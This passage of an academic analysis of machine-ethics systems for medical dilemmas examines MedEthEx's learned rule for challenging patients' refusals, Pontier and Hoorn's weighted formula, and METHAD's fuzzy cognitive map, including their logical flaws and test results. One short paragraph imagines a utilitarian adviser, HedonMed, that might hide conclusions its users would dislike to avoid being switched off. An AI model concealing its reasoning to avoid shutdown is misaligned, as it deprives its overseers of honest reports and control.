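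Two of the training cases are enough to prove them right, at least for the scale they used. Let *n*, *b* and *a* be positive weights for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. In the first case autonomy must outweigh the other two duties, so 3*a* > 4*n* + 4*b*. In the third case the other two must outweigh autonomy, so 2*n* + 2*b* > 2*a*. Doubling the second inequality gives 4*n* + 4*b* > 4*a*. Combined with the first, this implies 3*a* > 4*a*, which is impossible because *a* is positive.

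The difficulty comes from the scale, which scores a fully autonomous refusal only a point higher than a less than fully autonomous refusal. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +10 instead of +2, weights of 11 for nonmaleficence, 6 for beneficence and 10 for autonomy would give the same answer as the learned rule in all 18 cases.

### The learned rule

The rule has four alternative conditions. An action is preferable to the other if its duty differences meet at least one of them:

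1. Autonomy is at least +3.
2. Nonmaleficence is at least −1, beneficence at least −3 and autonomy at least −1.
3. Nonmaleficence is at least +1 and autonomy at least −2.
4. Beneficence is at least +3 and autonomy at least −2.

If a condition does not mention a duty, the difference on that duty can be anything down to −4, the lowest possible value.

Some of these minimums are odd numbers, even though the differences on nonmaleficence and beneficence are always even in this dilemma. This is because the program sets each minimum just one point above the value of a wrong answer it has to exclude. For example, it created the fourth condition for the patient with the facial growth, whose differences are 0, +4 and −2. The closest wrong answer is to keep pressing the man with the virus, which has differences of 0, +2 and −2. A minimum of +3 on beneficence excludes that answer, and also excludes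 accepting the refusals in cases 3 and 4, where the beneficence differences are negative. The only wrong answer left is to press the religious patient, which has differences of +4, +4 and −3, and a minimum of −2 on autonomy excludes it.

Together, the conditions settle all 18 cases. Under the first, the health worker accepts every fully autonomous refusal, which settles nine cases. Under the second, she also accepts a refusal that is not fully autonomous if the treatment would prevent no harm and bring at most a moderate improvement, which settles two more. Under the third, she tries again when a refusal is not fully autonomous and the treatment would prevent any harm, which settles six. In the last case, that of the man with the growth, treatment would prevent no harm but bring a large improvement, so she tries again under the fourth condition.

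Anderson and colleagues' complete rule is that a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence. In a conference paper of the same year, the team used five training cases instead of four, and the program reached the same rule, as stated in words.

The conditions cover more than the evidence supports. The team pictured the cases as points in a space with one axis for the difference in each duty. Each axis has nine values, from −4 to +4, so the space has 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 points, and the right answers to the 18 cases occupy only 18 of them. The conditions also cover large blocks of the remaining space, on the assumption that an action there is preferable until someone supplies a counterexample. The team admit that this can be somewhat speculative. They also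 point out that other sets of conditions would cover the same 18 answers, and that their program favours conditions that restrict as few duties as possible.

### A new case

The patient who refuses the antibiotic because of an irrational fear of medicines is not among the four training cases. His health worker would answer that he will probably die without the drug, that it would make his life much better, and that an inner constraint affects his decision. The program would convert her answers into these scores:

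- Trying again: +2 on nonmaleficence, +2 on beneficence, −1 on autonomy
- Accepting: −2 on nonmaleficence, −2 on beneficence, +1 on autonomy

MedEthEx would then test whether trying again is preferable. The differences are +4, +4 and −2. The first condition fails because −2 is less than +3, and the second fails because −2 is less than −1. The third holds, since +4 is at least +1 and −2 is at least −2. One condition is enough, so MedEthEx advises her to try again. The reverse test, of whether accepting is preferable, gives −4, −4 and +2, which meets none of the conditions.

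These scores differ from the religious patient's only in autonomy, where accepting the refusal scores +1 instead of +2. This reduces the autonomy difference in favour of accepting from +3 to +2, which reverses the advice.

In another example from Anderson and Anderson, a patient who understands the consequences refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons, but this time he risks only mild complications. Accepting his refusal has differences of −2, −2 and +3, which meets the first condition, so MedEthEx advises the doctor to accept it. Anderson and Anderson say medical ethicists would agree.

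### Training as reflective equilibrium

Ethicists can keep correcting the rule after the first four cases. The trainer, a separate part of the system, prompts an ethicist to describe a new case, estimate how far each action satisfies or violates each duty, and say which action seems right. It stores the case and must revise the rule's conditions if the action the ethicist chose meets none of them or the action she rejected meets one.

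The team modelled this on reflective equilibrium, but in Rawls's method the judgments can change too, whereas the trainer changes only the rule.

No rule could satisfy ethicists who gave opposite answers to two cases with identical scores. For instance, they might advise a doctor to try again with a patient who has refused once but to leave alone one who has refused five times, even though MedEthEx's three questions have the same answers for both. Anderson and Anderson think such a pair would show either that the cases differ in a morally relevant feature nobody has yet entered or that the scale is too coarse. They would then add a duty or more levels. They hoped eventually to start with a single duty and let the program discover, by questioning ethicists, how many more were needed.

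### What the team claimed for the rule

The team drew large conclusions from this small set of cases. Four examples were enough to produce a rule that covered the other 14, and they took this as support for their method. They also took the result as evidence for reflective equilibrium, since generalising from judgments about cases had yielded a plausible principle. They believed that nobody had stated this principle before, although it was implicit in what ethicists already thought.

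They argued that the rule also supports Ross's view that harm generally counts for more than benefit. When a refusal is not fully autonomous, even moderate harm is enough reason to challenge it, but a lost benefit has to be large to justify a challenge.

Their main claim was that the problem that had drawn them to principlism, devising a decision procedure for a theory with several prima facie duties, "can be solved at least in a constrained domain", and that artificial intelligence can help to solve it. People can dispute how much of the weighing the rule does, but they were confident enough in it to reuse it in EthEl, a program that reminds elderly patients to take their medication. They also planned to test it on other dilemmas involving the same three duties, and to try the method in fields such as law, business and journalism, which they expected to have their own sets of duties.

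## Did the learned rule supply the missing weighing procedure?

Anderson and colleagues claim to have solved the problem of competing duties in a constrained domain, and they are partly right. Two health workers who give MedEthEx the same answers about a patient get the same advice, and both can see which condition of the decision rule produced it. Beauchamp and Childress's book offers neither benefit. But the rule does much less weighing than its four conditions suggest, and it contradicts itself outside the 18 cases.

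### What a fully autonomous refusal is worth

MedEthEx's rule does not simply add up each action's scores on the duties. In the first training case, trying again with the religious patient scores 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 and accepting his refusal scores −2 − 2 + 2 = −2, so addition favors trying again, whereas the rule accepts his refusal. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, a critique of the Andersons' medication reminder EthEl, describes EthEl as adding up scores, but EthEl uses MedEthEx's rule. Giving each duty a fixed weight does not remove the conflict, because no positive weights fit both the religious patient and the man who denies that he has cancer.

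Weights work if we give fully autonomous refusals one value and all other refusals a different one, instead of multiplying the autonomy scores by a weight. The team published no such values, but it is easy to find some that fit. For example, each point of difference could count for 1 on nonmaleficence and 0.6 on beneficence, while a fully autonomous refusal counts for 7 and any other refusal for 1.5. The health worker then tries again if the total for nonmaleficence and beneficence is greater than the value of the refusal.

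| Training case | Harm and benefit | Refusal | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic, religious belief | 4 + 2.4 = 6.4 | 7 | Accept |
| Medicine for a virus, false rumours | 0 + 1.2 = 1.2 | 1.5 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy, denial | 2 + 1.2 = 3.2 | 1.5 | Try again |
| Facial surgery, depression | 0 + 2.4 = 2.4 | 1.5 | Try again |

The same values also give the learned rule's answer in the other 14 cases.

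Harm and benefit can never total more than 6.4, so no combination of them on the scale can outweigh a fully autonomous refusal. Within the 18 cases, then, the rule is a lexical ranking with full autonomy at the top, although the builders had not wanted a strict ranking. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* also points out that EthEl would never override a fully autonomous patient. For such patients, respect for autonomy is no longer a prima facie duty, because no other duty can override it.

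The ranking does protect MedEthEx against one objection. In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim imagine a company that testifies falsely against a manager and sends her to prison, to please the media and raise the share price. They argue that if ten thousand shareholders gain one point each, the Andersons must score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to forbid it, although −2 would do for one shareholder. This is a good objection to a program that adds up benefits without limit, but MedEthEx's scores stop at 2 however many people gain, and none of its conditions allows an autonomy difference below −2. The false testimony has a difference of −4, so the rule would never favour it. The drawback is that the rule could not justify such an infringement however much it benefited other people or prevented harm to them.

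The ranking depends on the team's answer about the religious patient. Anderson and colleagues justify that answer on the grounds that a patient should control what others do to his body. This is a good reason not to inject him against his will, but a health worker who talks to him again does nothing to his body. Ethicists broadly agree that doctors may not force treatment on a competent adult, but it is much less clear that they agree it is wrong to ask him to reconsider.

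If the team had decided that she should try again with him, fixed weights would have fitted all four training cases, for example 1 for nonmaleficence, 0.6 for beneficence and 0.75 for autonomy. So the team's reason for rejecting weights also depends on a disputable answer to one case.

### Deciding before the rule applies

In seven of the nine possible combinations of harm and benefit in this dilemma, MedEthEx's advice depends on whether the refusal is fully autonomous. Once the health worker knows that the treatment would do more than a little good, her answer about autonomy determines the advice.

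This holds for any values that fit the two cases, not only 7 and 1.5. Let *F* be the value of a fully autonomous refusal and *P* the value of any other refusal, and let *n* and *b* be the values of one point of nonmaleficence and one of beneficence. The religious patient's case requires *F* > 4*n* + 4*b*, and the case of the man with the facial growth requires *P* < 4*b*. *F* must therefore exceed *P* by more than 4*n*, the value of preventing the worst harm on the scale. A health worker thus alters the balance more by changing her judgement of whether a refusal is fully autonomous than by changing her estimate of the harm from none to severe.

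A nurse's answer about a patient's autonomy depends on how she interprets the word "sufficiently". Suppose a woman refuses a second operation two days after her first. She understands the risks, but she is in pain and on morphine. One nurse thinks she is sufficiently free of the influence of the pain and morphine to decide, and another does not. If the operation would prevent serious harm, MedEthEx advises the first nurse to accept the refusal and the second to challenge it, so the program does not resolve their disagreement.

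Clouser and Gert's complaint that the principles only name considerations therefore applies to MedEthEx too. Its definition of a fully autonomous decision lists several considerations but gives no measure of how much of each is too much. The branching questions help the user more than the bare word "autonomy" does, but the program did not learn them. It learned only how to combine the resulting scores. In a 2011 passage that Hooker and Kim quote, the Andersons say they used ethicists' intuitions to set the scores as well as to pick the right actions.

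The questions do make it harder to rationalise a decision. A tired physician who wants to go home can no longer just write that she respected the patient's autonomy. She has to state that he understood the prognosis, was not in much pain and was under no pressure from his family, and a colleague can check these answers.

A conscientious physician who follows Buchanan and Brock will demand more understanding and calm from a patient who might die than from one who might miss a little comfort. The risk of death then affects her answer about autonomy, and MedEthEx counts it again under nonmaleficence and beneficence. She would be weighing the duties when answering a question that the program treats as factual.

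People can even disagree about whether an action infringes autonomy. Hooker and Kim discuss a case from the Andersons' work in which a patient does not want to take a drug at the prescribed time. The drug would make the patient a little more comfortable, and a machine must decide whether to notify a supervisor. The Andersons score notifying as a violation of autonomy and conclude that the machine should not do it. Hooker and Kim looked for the justification in Buchanan and Brock's book and found only that this was the two experts' opinion.

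They propose that an action violates someone's autonomy only if it interferes, without that person's consent, with something the person has coherent reasons for doing. A patient may prefer that the supervisor not know, but notifying the supervisor does not stop the patient from doing anything. By this test, another conversation with the religious patient would not violate his autonomy either, since he could still refuse the drug. MedEthEx's central conflict would disappear. But the test seems too weak, because a doctor who came back every hour to argue with him would also pass it.

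### When harm and benefit conflict

In the 18 cases, harm and benefit never conflict. Treatment may prevent harm, improve the patient's life, do both or do neither, but the health worker never has to decide whether to risk harm to gain a benefit, a decision doctors face constantly.

Suppose a drug would very probably end a patient's crippling joint pain but would also blind her. She says she will accept whatever her doctor decides, so respect for autonomy favours neither giving the drug nor withholding it.

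| Action | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribe the drug | −2 | +2 |
| Withhold it | +2 | −2 |

Prescribing has a difference of +4 on beneficence and 0 on autonomy. This meets the condition of at least +3 on beneficence and −2 on autonomy, so prescribing is preferable to withholding. Withholding has a difference of +4 on nonmaleficence and 0 on autonomy. This meets the condition of at least +1 on nonmaleficence and −2 on autonomy, so withholding is also preferable to prescribing.

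The team did not report this contradiction, but it follows from their conditions. Of the 729 combinations of duty differences that the scale allows, 151, or about a fifth, make each action preferable to the other. These include the case where the two actions have identical scores, because differences of 0, 0 and 0 meet the condition that requires at least −1, −3 and −1. The rule therefore makes any action preferable to itself.

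It is fair to test the rule outside its original dilemma because the team planned to try it on other dilemmas involving the same duties. In the case of the joint drug, the rule makes the same action both right and wrong, which the team's own tests for an ethical theory rule out. The learning method could not prevent this contradiction because it only keeps the rule from covering examples labelled false, and no example involved a conflict between harm and benefit.

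Adding up values would avoid the contradiction, since two totals cannot each be higher than the other. But the 18 cases do not determine the values. If a point of harm counts for 0.8 and a point of benefit for 0.7, and the refusals keep their values of 7 and 1.5, all 18 answers are correct. They are also correct if a point of harm counts for 2, a point of benefit for 0.4 and a fully autonomous refusal for 10.

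Now suppose the joint drug would damage the patient's hearing only somewhat, so the difference on nonmaleficence is 2 and the difference on beneficence is still 4. With the first set of values, the benefit is worth 2.8 and the harm 1.6, so the doctor should prescribe the drug. With the second, the benefit is worth 1.6 and the harm 4, so he should not. Ethicists could accept every answer MedEthEx gives about refusals and still not know what it should advise here.

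Anderson and colleagues said their rule supported Ross's view that harm counts for more than benefit. The four training cases do not establish even this. Values of 0.2 for harm and 0.6 for benefit fit all four cases if the refusals are valued at 7 and 1.5, yet they make harm count for only a third as much as benefit. Ruling out such values requires a case like this one: a patient refuses a vaccination because he is terrified of needles, and the vaccine may prevent moderate harm but will not improve his life. On these values the harm comes to only 0.4, so the health worker should accept his refusal, whereas under the learned rule she should try again.

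The program did not learn this from any training case. The differences in beneficence and autonomy are the same for the man with cancer and the man with the virus, so the program had to use harm to tell them apart. It then produced a condition that requires some harm but no benefit, because it favours conditions that restrict few duties. The team's diagram of all 18 right answers includes the rule's answer for the needle case, so they evidently agreed with it. But if so, their own judgment supports Ross, and the program has added nothing to it.

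### Harm that the health worker does not cause

Another problem with the comparison with Ross is that he was comparing injuring someone with failing to help. In MedEthEx's dilemma, the health worker either talks to the patient again or leaves him alone, and neither injures him. So on Beauchamp and Childress's definition, nonmaleficence doesn't apply to any of the 18 cases, and the rule compares two forms of beneficence, preventing harm and improving someone's life.

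The team had praised Ross for separating harm from benefit because this explains why it is wrong to kill one person to save five. MedEthEx's scores cannot capture that explanation, because letting the five die counts as failing to prevent severe harm and scores −2 on nonmaleficence, the same as killing the one. The score also depends on the number of people affected, so on a scale with more levels, letting the five die might score worse than killing the one.

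The scoring also counts some losses twice. The man with cancer stands to lose a few months of life, and the team enters those months both as a harm, because he dies sooner, and as a lost benefit, because he misses a somewhat longer life. If they counted the months only as a benefit, his case would have the same scores as that of the man with the virus but the opposite answer, so no rule could fit both. The program can distinguish the two cases only because the team also counts the months as a harm.

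This is easy enough to repair while the program deals only with refusals. The team could rename the duty "preventing harm", or merge it with beneficence and use a scale with more levels. The problem matters more once the rule applies to treatments that can injure people. A doctor who blinds a patient with a drug and one who fails to stop her going blind would get the same score on nonmaleficence. Ross would object to that, as would Beauchamp and Childress.

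### Can a machine learn ethics from ethicists?

All of MedEthEx's right answers come from ethicists' intuitions. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, object to training machines this way. They cite experiments in which professional philosophers' moral judgments were as vulnerable to irrelevant factors as other people's, including studies by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman of the order in which people read cases. These experiments are better evidence than Hooker and Kim's earlier source, a review of how ethicists behave, which they admitted did not study ethicists' intuitions directly. Order effects would be a practical problem for MedEthEx's trainer because it takes cases from an ethicist one at a time and would store an answer as a moral judgment even if it depended on which case came before.

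Kim and colleagues also argue that nobody can validly infer what people ought to do from facts about what people do or believe. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned racist and misogynistic language from the people who tweeted at it. The argument has less force against MedEthEx, which did not learn from anyone's behaviour. Its four training examples are judgments about what a health worker should do, and someone who accepts them can generalise from them without inferring an "ought" from an "is". The objection does apply to someone who accepts them only because ethicists hold them. But anyone can read four judgments and disagree with them, which is hardly possible with millions of tweets.

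They also object that learning principles from data is circular, because people need principles to tell good data from bad. A defender of reflective equilibrium can reply that principles and judgments can each be used to correct the other. This reply does not apply to MedEthEx's trainer as it stands, because it changes only the rule, not the judgments.

Kim and colleagues would start from principles that philosophers can defend independently. One is that a person's reasons for acting must still hold if everyone with those reasons acted in the same way. An ambulance driver who uses the siren on every trip to save time fails this test if other drivers would ignore sirens once every ambulance driver did the same. Observation is needed only to find out whether they would. Another principle is respect for autonomy, and a third is to choose the action with the greatest expected benefit among those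 that pass the first two tests.

This approach also ranks the principles instead of weighing them, and it has odd results. In one of their examples, a pedestrian runs in front of a car while another car follows close behind. They conclude that the driver must brake, because failing to brake is incompatible with the pedestrian's plans, while it is possible, even if improbable, that the car behind will stop in time. Before deciding, most people would want to know how likely the second car is to stop and how many passengers it has.

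*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* objects to letting intuition override theory in the long run. It proposes HedonMed, a utilitarian successor to EthEl that would start with the experts' values but could later abandon them if they conflicted with its welfare calculations. But HedonMed must avoid advice so shocking that its users would switch it off, so it would still depend on their intuitions and might hide the conclusions they most needed to examine.

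### Learning only where ethicists agree

The Andersons reply that ethicists have "an expertise that comes from thinking long and deeply about ethical matters" (quoted in Hooker and Kim), and that a program should learn only from cases on which the experts agree. This is a sensible precaution, because if one ethicist was tired or had just read a misleading example, the others will probably not share the mistake. But it does not help against biases that ethicists have in common.

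The MedEthEx team, however, assumed the agreement and did not measure it. They could have sent the 18 cases to fifty bioethicists and kept only those on which nearly all gave the same answer. That test might have excluded the case of the religious patient, and without it, none of the training cases would have supported ranking full autonomy above everything else.

Learning from agreement also limits what the rule can add. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* calls the agreed cases the "easy" ones, but principlism's critics were objecting to how it handles the hard ones. A rule learned from easy cases could still help with hard ones, as a casuist's settled cases do, but this rule gives two opposite answers in the hard case of the joint drug. Hooker and Kim add that the Andersons hope machine ethics will produce breakthroughs in dilemmas that ethicists cannot resolve, which is hard to reconcile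 with learning only what ethicists already agree on.

The Andersons also expect ethicists to refine the rule as new cases come up. Suppose an ethicist tells the trainer that the doctor should withhold the drug that causes blindness. To exclude the opposite answer, the program could add a minimum of −3 on nonmaleficence to the condition that favours large benefits. But if the drug would only damage the patient's hearing, prescribing it has a difference of −2 on nonmaleficence and still meets the amended condition, while withholding it still meets the condition about harm. The rule again gives both answers, so the ethicist has to judge that case too.

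Refinement can therefore work, but each time the ethicist does the weighing and the program stores the result. Storing it has some value, because the next doctor with a similar patient gets the same advice, and anyone who objects to the advice can find the case it came from.

### A standard to judge the machine by

van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, doubt that there is anything reliable for such a machine to learn. A machine can reason better than people about ethics, they argue, only if there is a standard of moral truth to judge it by, and every account of how we know moral truths faces serious objections. They think a machine's consistency is a public good only if the moral truths are known in advance. They want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

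They object to machines that reason about moral situations without a person's input at the time, so their criticism only partly applies to MedEthEx, where a health worker answers the program's questions and makes the decision. They don't object to Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and tells the operator when the caller's breathing and speech suggest a heart attack, because the operator stays in charge, as the health worker does with MedEthEx. But doctors can later find out whether Corti's caller had a heart attack, whereas nobody can later test whether the health worker should have accepted the refusal.

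Still, the demand for a standard of moral truth seems too strong. Medical schools teach and examine ethics without having settled how anyone knows moral truths, and an examiner can fail a student who would lie to get a patient's consent. A few clear cases are enough to expose some bad rules, but not to show that a rule is right everywhere. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's point about consistency is a good one here, because a physician who wrongly leaves religious patients alone affects her own patients, whereas a program with the same mistake would repeat it in every hospital that used it.

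Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018), in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, raise a similar worry about programs that many people use, and add that some dilemmas may have no solution. If there are several basic values and no common measure for them, we may be able to rank some pairs of actions but not others. A machine could not learn the right answer to a dilemma that has none, and if it answered anyway, it would spread its programmers' values to people who do not share them.

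The Andersons would leave hard cases to people. Hooker and Kim object that a machine sometimes has to act, and that doing nothing is also a choice. That is a problem for a robot alone with a patient but hardly for an adviser, whose user has to decide anyway. Cave and colleagues warn that people who rely on a machine for ordinary decisions get less practice and may be badly prepared for the difficult ones it leaves to them.

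MedEthEx would also have to recognise hard cases, but its rule can never find that neither action is preferable, because at least one action meets a condition in each of the 729 combinations. The programmer could make some use of the contradictions by having the program test both directions and refer the case to the user whenever both succeed. The program would then leave the decision about the joint drug to the doctor. But it would still give a single firm answer about the religious patient, and one to each of the two nurses who disagree about the woman on morphine.

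## What happened when the principles were given numerical weights?

Anderson and colleagues had rejected fixed weights for the duties when they designed MedEthEx. Matthijs Pontier and Johan Hoorn, two researchers at VU University Amsterdam, used them anyway. Pontier and Hoorn (2012), in *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do*, describe a moral reasoner that scores each action on three principles, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results:

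Morality of an action = (1 × autonomy) + (0.74 × nonmaleficence) + (0.52 × beneficence)

Scores run from −1, for an action that completely frustrates a principle, to +1, for one that completely serves it. The reasoner recommends the action with the highest total.

The formula comes from Silicon Coppélia, a model of emotional decision-making that Pontier and Hoorn had both worked on. The model multiplies how much an action furthers a goal by the goal's importance, and they treated the principles as three more goals. They regarded the total as an estimate of the action's effect on everyone's utility. Ross would have rejected this reading, since he thought it could be right to keep a promise even when breaking it would do slightly more good, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on that reading.

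Pontier and Hoorn ordered the weights according to the Andersons' summary of MedEthEx's rule. Autonomy comes highest because a fully autonomous refusal always stands. Nonmaleficence comes above beneficence because any preventable harm justifies challenging a refusal that is not fully autonomous, whereas a lost benefit justifies a challenge only if it is large. The summary gives only the order, and Pontier and Hoorn offer no reason for choosing 0.74 rather than, say, 0.8.

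They tried the reasoner on six cases, all familiar from the work on MedEthEx, and compared its answers with those they attributed to Buchanan and Brock. The scores are half of MedEthEx's, so accepting a fully autonomous refusal scores 1 on autonomy and accepting any other refusal scores 0.5. The formula gives these totals:

| Case | Try again | Accept the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic, irrational fear | 0.76 | −0.76 |
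| Antibiotic, religious belief, risk of death | 0.76 | −0.26 + 2 = 1.74 |
| Antibiotic, religious belief, risk of mild complications | 0.13 | 0.37 + 2 = 2.37 |
| Medicine for a virus, false rumours | −0.24 | 0.24 |
| Chemotherapy, denial | 0.13 | −0.13 |
| Facial surgery, depression | 0.02 | −0.02 |

(A few of the totals that Pontier and Hoorn print differ from these by some hundredths, which changes none of the answers.)

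The reasoner's answers matched the ethicists' in all six cases. But Pontier and Hoorn had chosen the weights to fit a rule that already summarised cases like these, and they held back no other cases for testing. Some of the matches also depend on small differences in the weights. If beneficence had a weight of 0.49 instead of 0.52, the reasoner's advice would be to leave the man with the facial growth alone.

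### The extra two points

The 2 that appears twice in the table comes from a separate rule, which adds two points to any action with the highest possible autonomy score so that the program never recommends challenging a fully autonomous decision. Pontier and Hoorn report that only one of the six cases needed this rule, the one in which the religious patient may die. With the weights alone, accepting his refusal scores −0.26 and trying again scores 0.76, so the program would have recommended trying again. When the religious patient risks only mild complications, accepting his refusal scores higher without the rule, at 0.37 to 0.13.

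The rule would have been needed even with better weights. The scores are MedEthEx's divided by two, so the earlier proof still shows that no positive weights fit both the religious patient and the man who denies that he has cancer. Anything over 1.02 extra points would have been enough for the religious patient. With 2 extra points, no amount of harm or benefit on the scale can outweigh a fully autonomous refusal, so the reasoner weighs autonomy against harm and benefit only when a refusal is less than fully autonomous.

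Pontier and Hoorn had doubts about the case that made them add the rule. They suspect that most laypeople might question the refusal of a life-saving drug. They also wonder whether a religious leader is pressuring the patient, which would be an outside constraint. If so, accepting the patient's refusal scores only 0.5 on autonomy, he loses the two extra points, and the advice reverses.

Pontier and Hoorn also worry about euthanasia. A fully autonomous request to die would get the same scores as the religious patient's refusal, so the reasoner would favour granting it, although many countries forbid active euthanasia. Countries that permit it usually require hopeless suffering. But on the Andersons' definition, severe pain is an inner constraint, so a patient in hopeless suffering can't make a fully autonomous decision. The request would therefore lose the extra points for full autonomy because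 of the same suffering that makes it legal. Pontier and Hoorn also ask whether death would still count as a harm to such a patient, which their formula can't determine until somebody enters a score.

The weights fail to reproduce part of the rule that inspired them. One example is the patient who is terrified of needles and refuses a vaccination that could prevent only moderate harm. Trying again scores −0.5 on autonomy and 0.5 on nonmaleficence, for a weighted total of −0.5 + 0.37 = −0.13, while accepting his refusal scores 0.13. The reasoner would therefore accept the refusal, but MedEthEx's rule, which Pontier and Hoorn cite as the consensus, favours challenging it. They could get that answer only by giving nonmaleficence more weight than autonomy, which would contradict their ordering. None of the six cases has this combination of scores, so the comparison with the ethicists did not reveal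 the problem.

The one real advantage of fixed weights is consistency. MedEthEx's rule contradicted itself about the drug that would end a patient's joint pain but blind her. With fixed weights, prescribing has a total of −0.74 + 0.52 = −0.22 and withholding has 0.22, so the reasoner would withhold the drug. If the drug only damaged her hearing somewhat, the total for prescribing would be −0.37 + 0.52 = 0.15, and the reasoner would prescribe it. Both answers are sensible. However, weights of 0.5 for nonmaleficence and 0.6 for beneficence would match the ethicists in all six cases just as well, and with those weights the reasoner would prescribe the drug that blinds her.

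### What METHAD asks the doctor

Pontier and Hoorn set their weights by hand. Meier and colleagues wanted METHAD, whose form has twenty questions, to learn its weights from cases and to handle far more than refusals of treatment.

The form starts with the patient's present health and what would probably happen without the intervention. The team wanted this as a baseline because an extra month of life may mean little to one patient and a great deal to another.

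For beneficence, the doctor enters how much the intervention could lengthen the patient's life and improve its quality, and how likely each benefit is. These aims can conflict, as when dialysis keeps people alive but makes their lives less pleasant, so a slider lets the patient indicate which matters more to him. The doctor measures quality of life outside METHAD, using a questionnaire that suits the illness, and enters the score. This is preferably done with the patient's help, because outsiders often underestimate how good life with a disability is.

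METHAD's questions about nonmaleficence cover how much the intervention could shorten the patient's life or reduce its quality, how likely that is, and whether the patient is willing to take the risk. Nonmaleficence in METHAD is thus limited to harm that the treatment causes. This is closer to Beauchamp and Childress than MedEthEx, which also counted a failure to prevent harm.

For autonomy, the doctor enters what the patient wants, whether the patient is of age, and how capable the patient is of making the decision. Doctors usually judge capacity as all or nothing, but the team added "marginally capable" and "moderately capable" as an experiment, because patients who lack full capacity often still have preferences worth considering. The doctor also enters how well an advance directive fits the situation and how much a surrogate knows about the patient's wishes. If nobody knows what the patient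 would want, METHAD should rely on beneficence and nonmaleficence alone.

### How the map turns answers into advice

METHAD combines the answers in a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of concepts joined by weighted links. The map has 21 nodes and 54 links. Some nodes stand for facts, such as whether the patient is of age, some for the three principles, and one for the recommendation. The program repeatedly updates the nodes' values until they settle. A positive link raises the value of the node it leads to, and a negative link lowers it. For example, a loss in quality of life lowers the value of nonmaleficence through a negative link.

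At each step, every node does the same thing:

1. It takes the value of each node that influences it, multiplies it by the weight of the link, and adds up the results.
2. It converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped curve.
3. It passes that number along its own links.

Here is one update of the autonomy node, with invented numbers. Suppose only two links lead into it, from capacity (weight 0.9) and from being of age (weight 0.6). Suppose also that the S-shaped curve is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), where x is the sum from the first step.

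- For a fully capable adult, the sum is (0.9 × 1) + (0.6 × 1) = 1.5, and the curve turns this into 0.82.
- For an adult with no capacity, the sum is (0.9 × 0) + (0.6 × 1) = 0.6, which becomes 0.65.

If the link from autonomy to the node for following the patient's wishes had a weight of 0.7, autonomy would contribute about 0.57 to that node in the next step for the capable patient and about 0.45 for the other patient. The program repeats these steps until the values stop changing, then reads the recommendation from the output node.

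In Pontier and Hoorn's formula, a point of autonomy always adds the same amount. The map uses an S-shaped logistic curve instead, so adding 0.9 to a sum of 0 raises a node's value by 0.21, but adding 0.9 to a sum of 3 raises it by only 0.03. How much a fact matters therefore depends on what else is true of the patient, which is what Ross and his followers say about duties. For the same reason, the weight of capacity's link does not by itself show how important capacity is.

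Meier and colleagues chose this type of model as a compromise. Deep neural networks need enormous numbers of examples, and their nodes usually have no meaning a person can recognise. Logical rules like MedEthEx's are easy to read, but the team thought that rules covering the many interacting factors in a hospital case would become long and convoluted. With a map, the team's ethicists could help design the links by saying which concepts belonged in it and which should influence which. The programmers could translate that directly, so only the weights remained to be found.

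### Where the weights came from

A genetic algorithm found the weights. It starts with many random guesses, each a complete set of weights for the map. It tests every guess on the training cases and keeps those whose recommendations come closest to the right answers. It then combines these into a new generation of guesses, adds a few random changes, and repeats the process until the results are good enough or stop improving.

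The team needed a source of right answers. They rejected court judgments because courts take account of things that are irrelevant to ethics, and surveys of the public because these could not present cases in enough detail. They chose cases from clinical ethics committees, which they found in seven published collections. They used the solution a book suggested if there was one, and otherwise ethicists at their institute specified what a committee would most likely decide.

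Predicting what a committee will decide is different from judging what it should decide. An ethicist may expect a committee to defer to the parents of a sick child and still think that would be wrong. Meier and colleagues acknowledge that committees' decisions are not objectively right and say that METHAD aims to imitate the advice committees usually give, so its results don't show whether that advice is good.

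To help the algorithm identify which facts mattered, the team also added copies of the cases with only one answer changed in each. If the right advice stays the same when the patient is 70 instead of 40, for instance, age should have little weight.

### Three quarters of the unseen cases

METHAD's database had 69 cases, too few to set many aside for testing, so the team used threefold cross-validation. They randomly split the cases three times into two thirds for training and one third for testing, keeping the mix of case types about the same in each part. Because a genetic algorithm depends partly on chance, they trained ten models on each split and averaged the results of all thirty. An output of 0.5 or more counted as a recommendation to go ahead with the intervention.

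METHAD agreed with the ethicists in 92 per cent of the training cases and 75 per cent of the 23 test cases, or roughly 17 of them. Its outputs differed from the ethicists' answers by 0.11 on average in training and 0.23 in testing.

| Type of case | Number of cases | Agreement in training | Agreement in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's refusal of treatment | 11 | 100% | 92% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 95% | 83% |
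| Consent in minors | 11 | 94% | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 97% | 75% |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 82% | 68% |
| Request for or provision of futile treatment | 9 | 87% | 60% |
| Mental health | 3 | 68% | 27% |

METHAD did worse than chance on mental health, although three cases are too few to show much. The 60 per cent result on futile treatment is more worrying, because it comes from nine cases and METHAD's outputs there differed from the ethicists' answers by an average of 0.32, more than for any other type of case.

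The percentages don't measure how close each answer was. An output of 0.45 counts as wrong if the ethicists' answer was 0.6, while an output of 0.55 counts as right if their answer was 1. The significance of the 75 per cent figure also depends on how often the ethicists favoured treatment. If they did so in 60 per cent of cases, a program that always recommended treatment would score 60 per cent.

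The altered cases could also have made the test too easy, because METHAD may have been trained on an original case and its answer, then tested on a near-copy.

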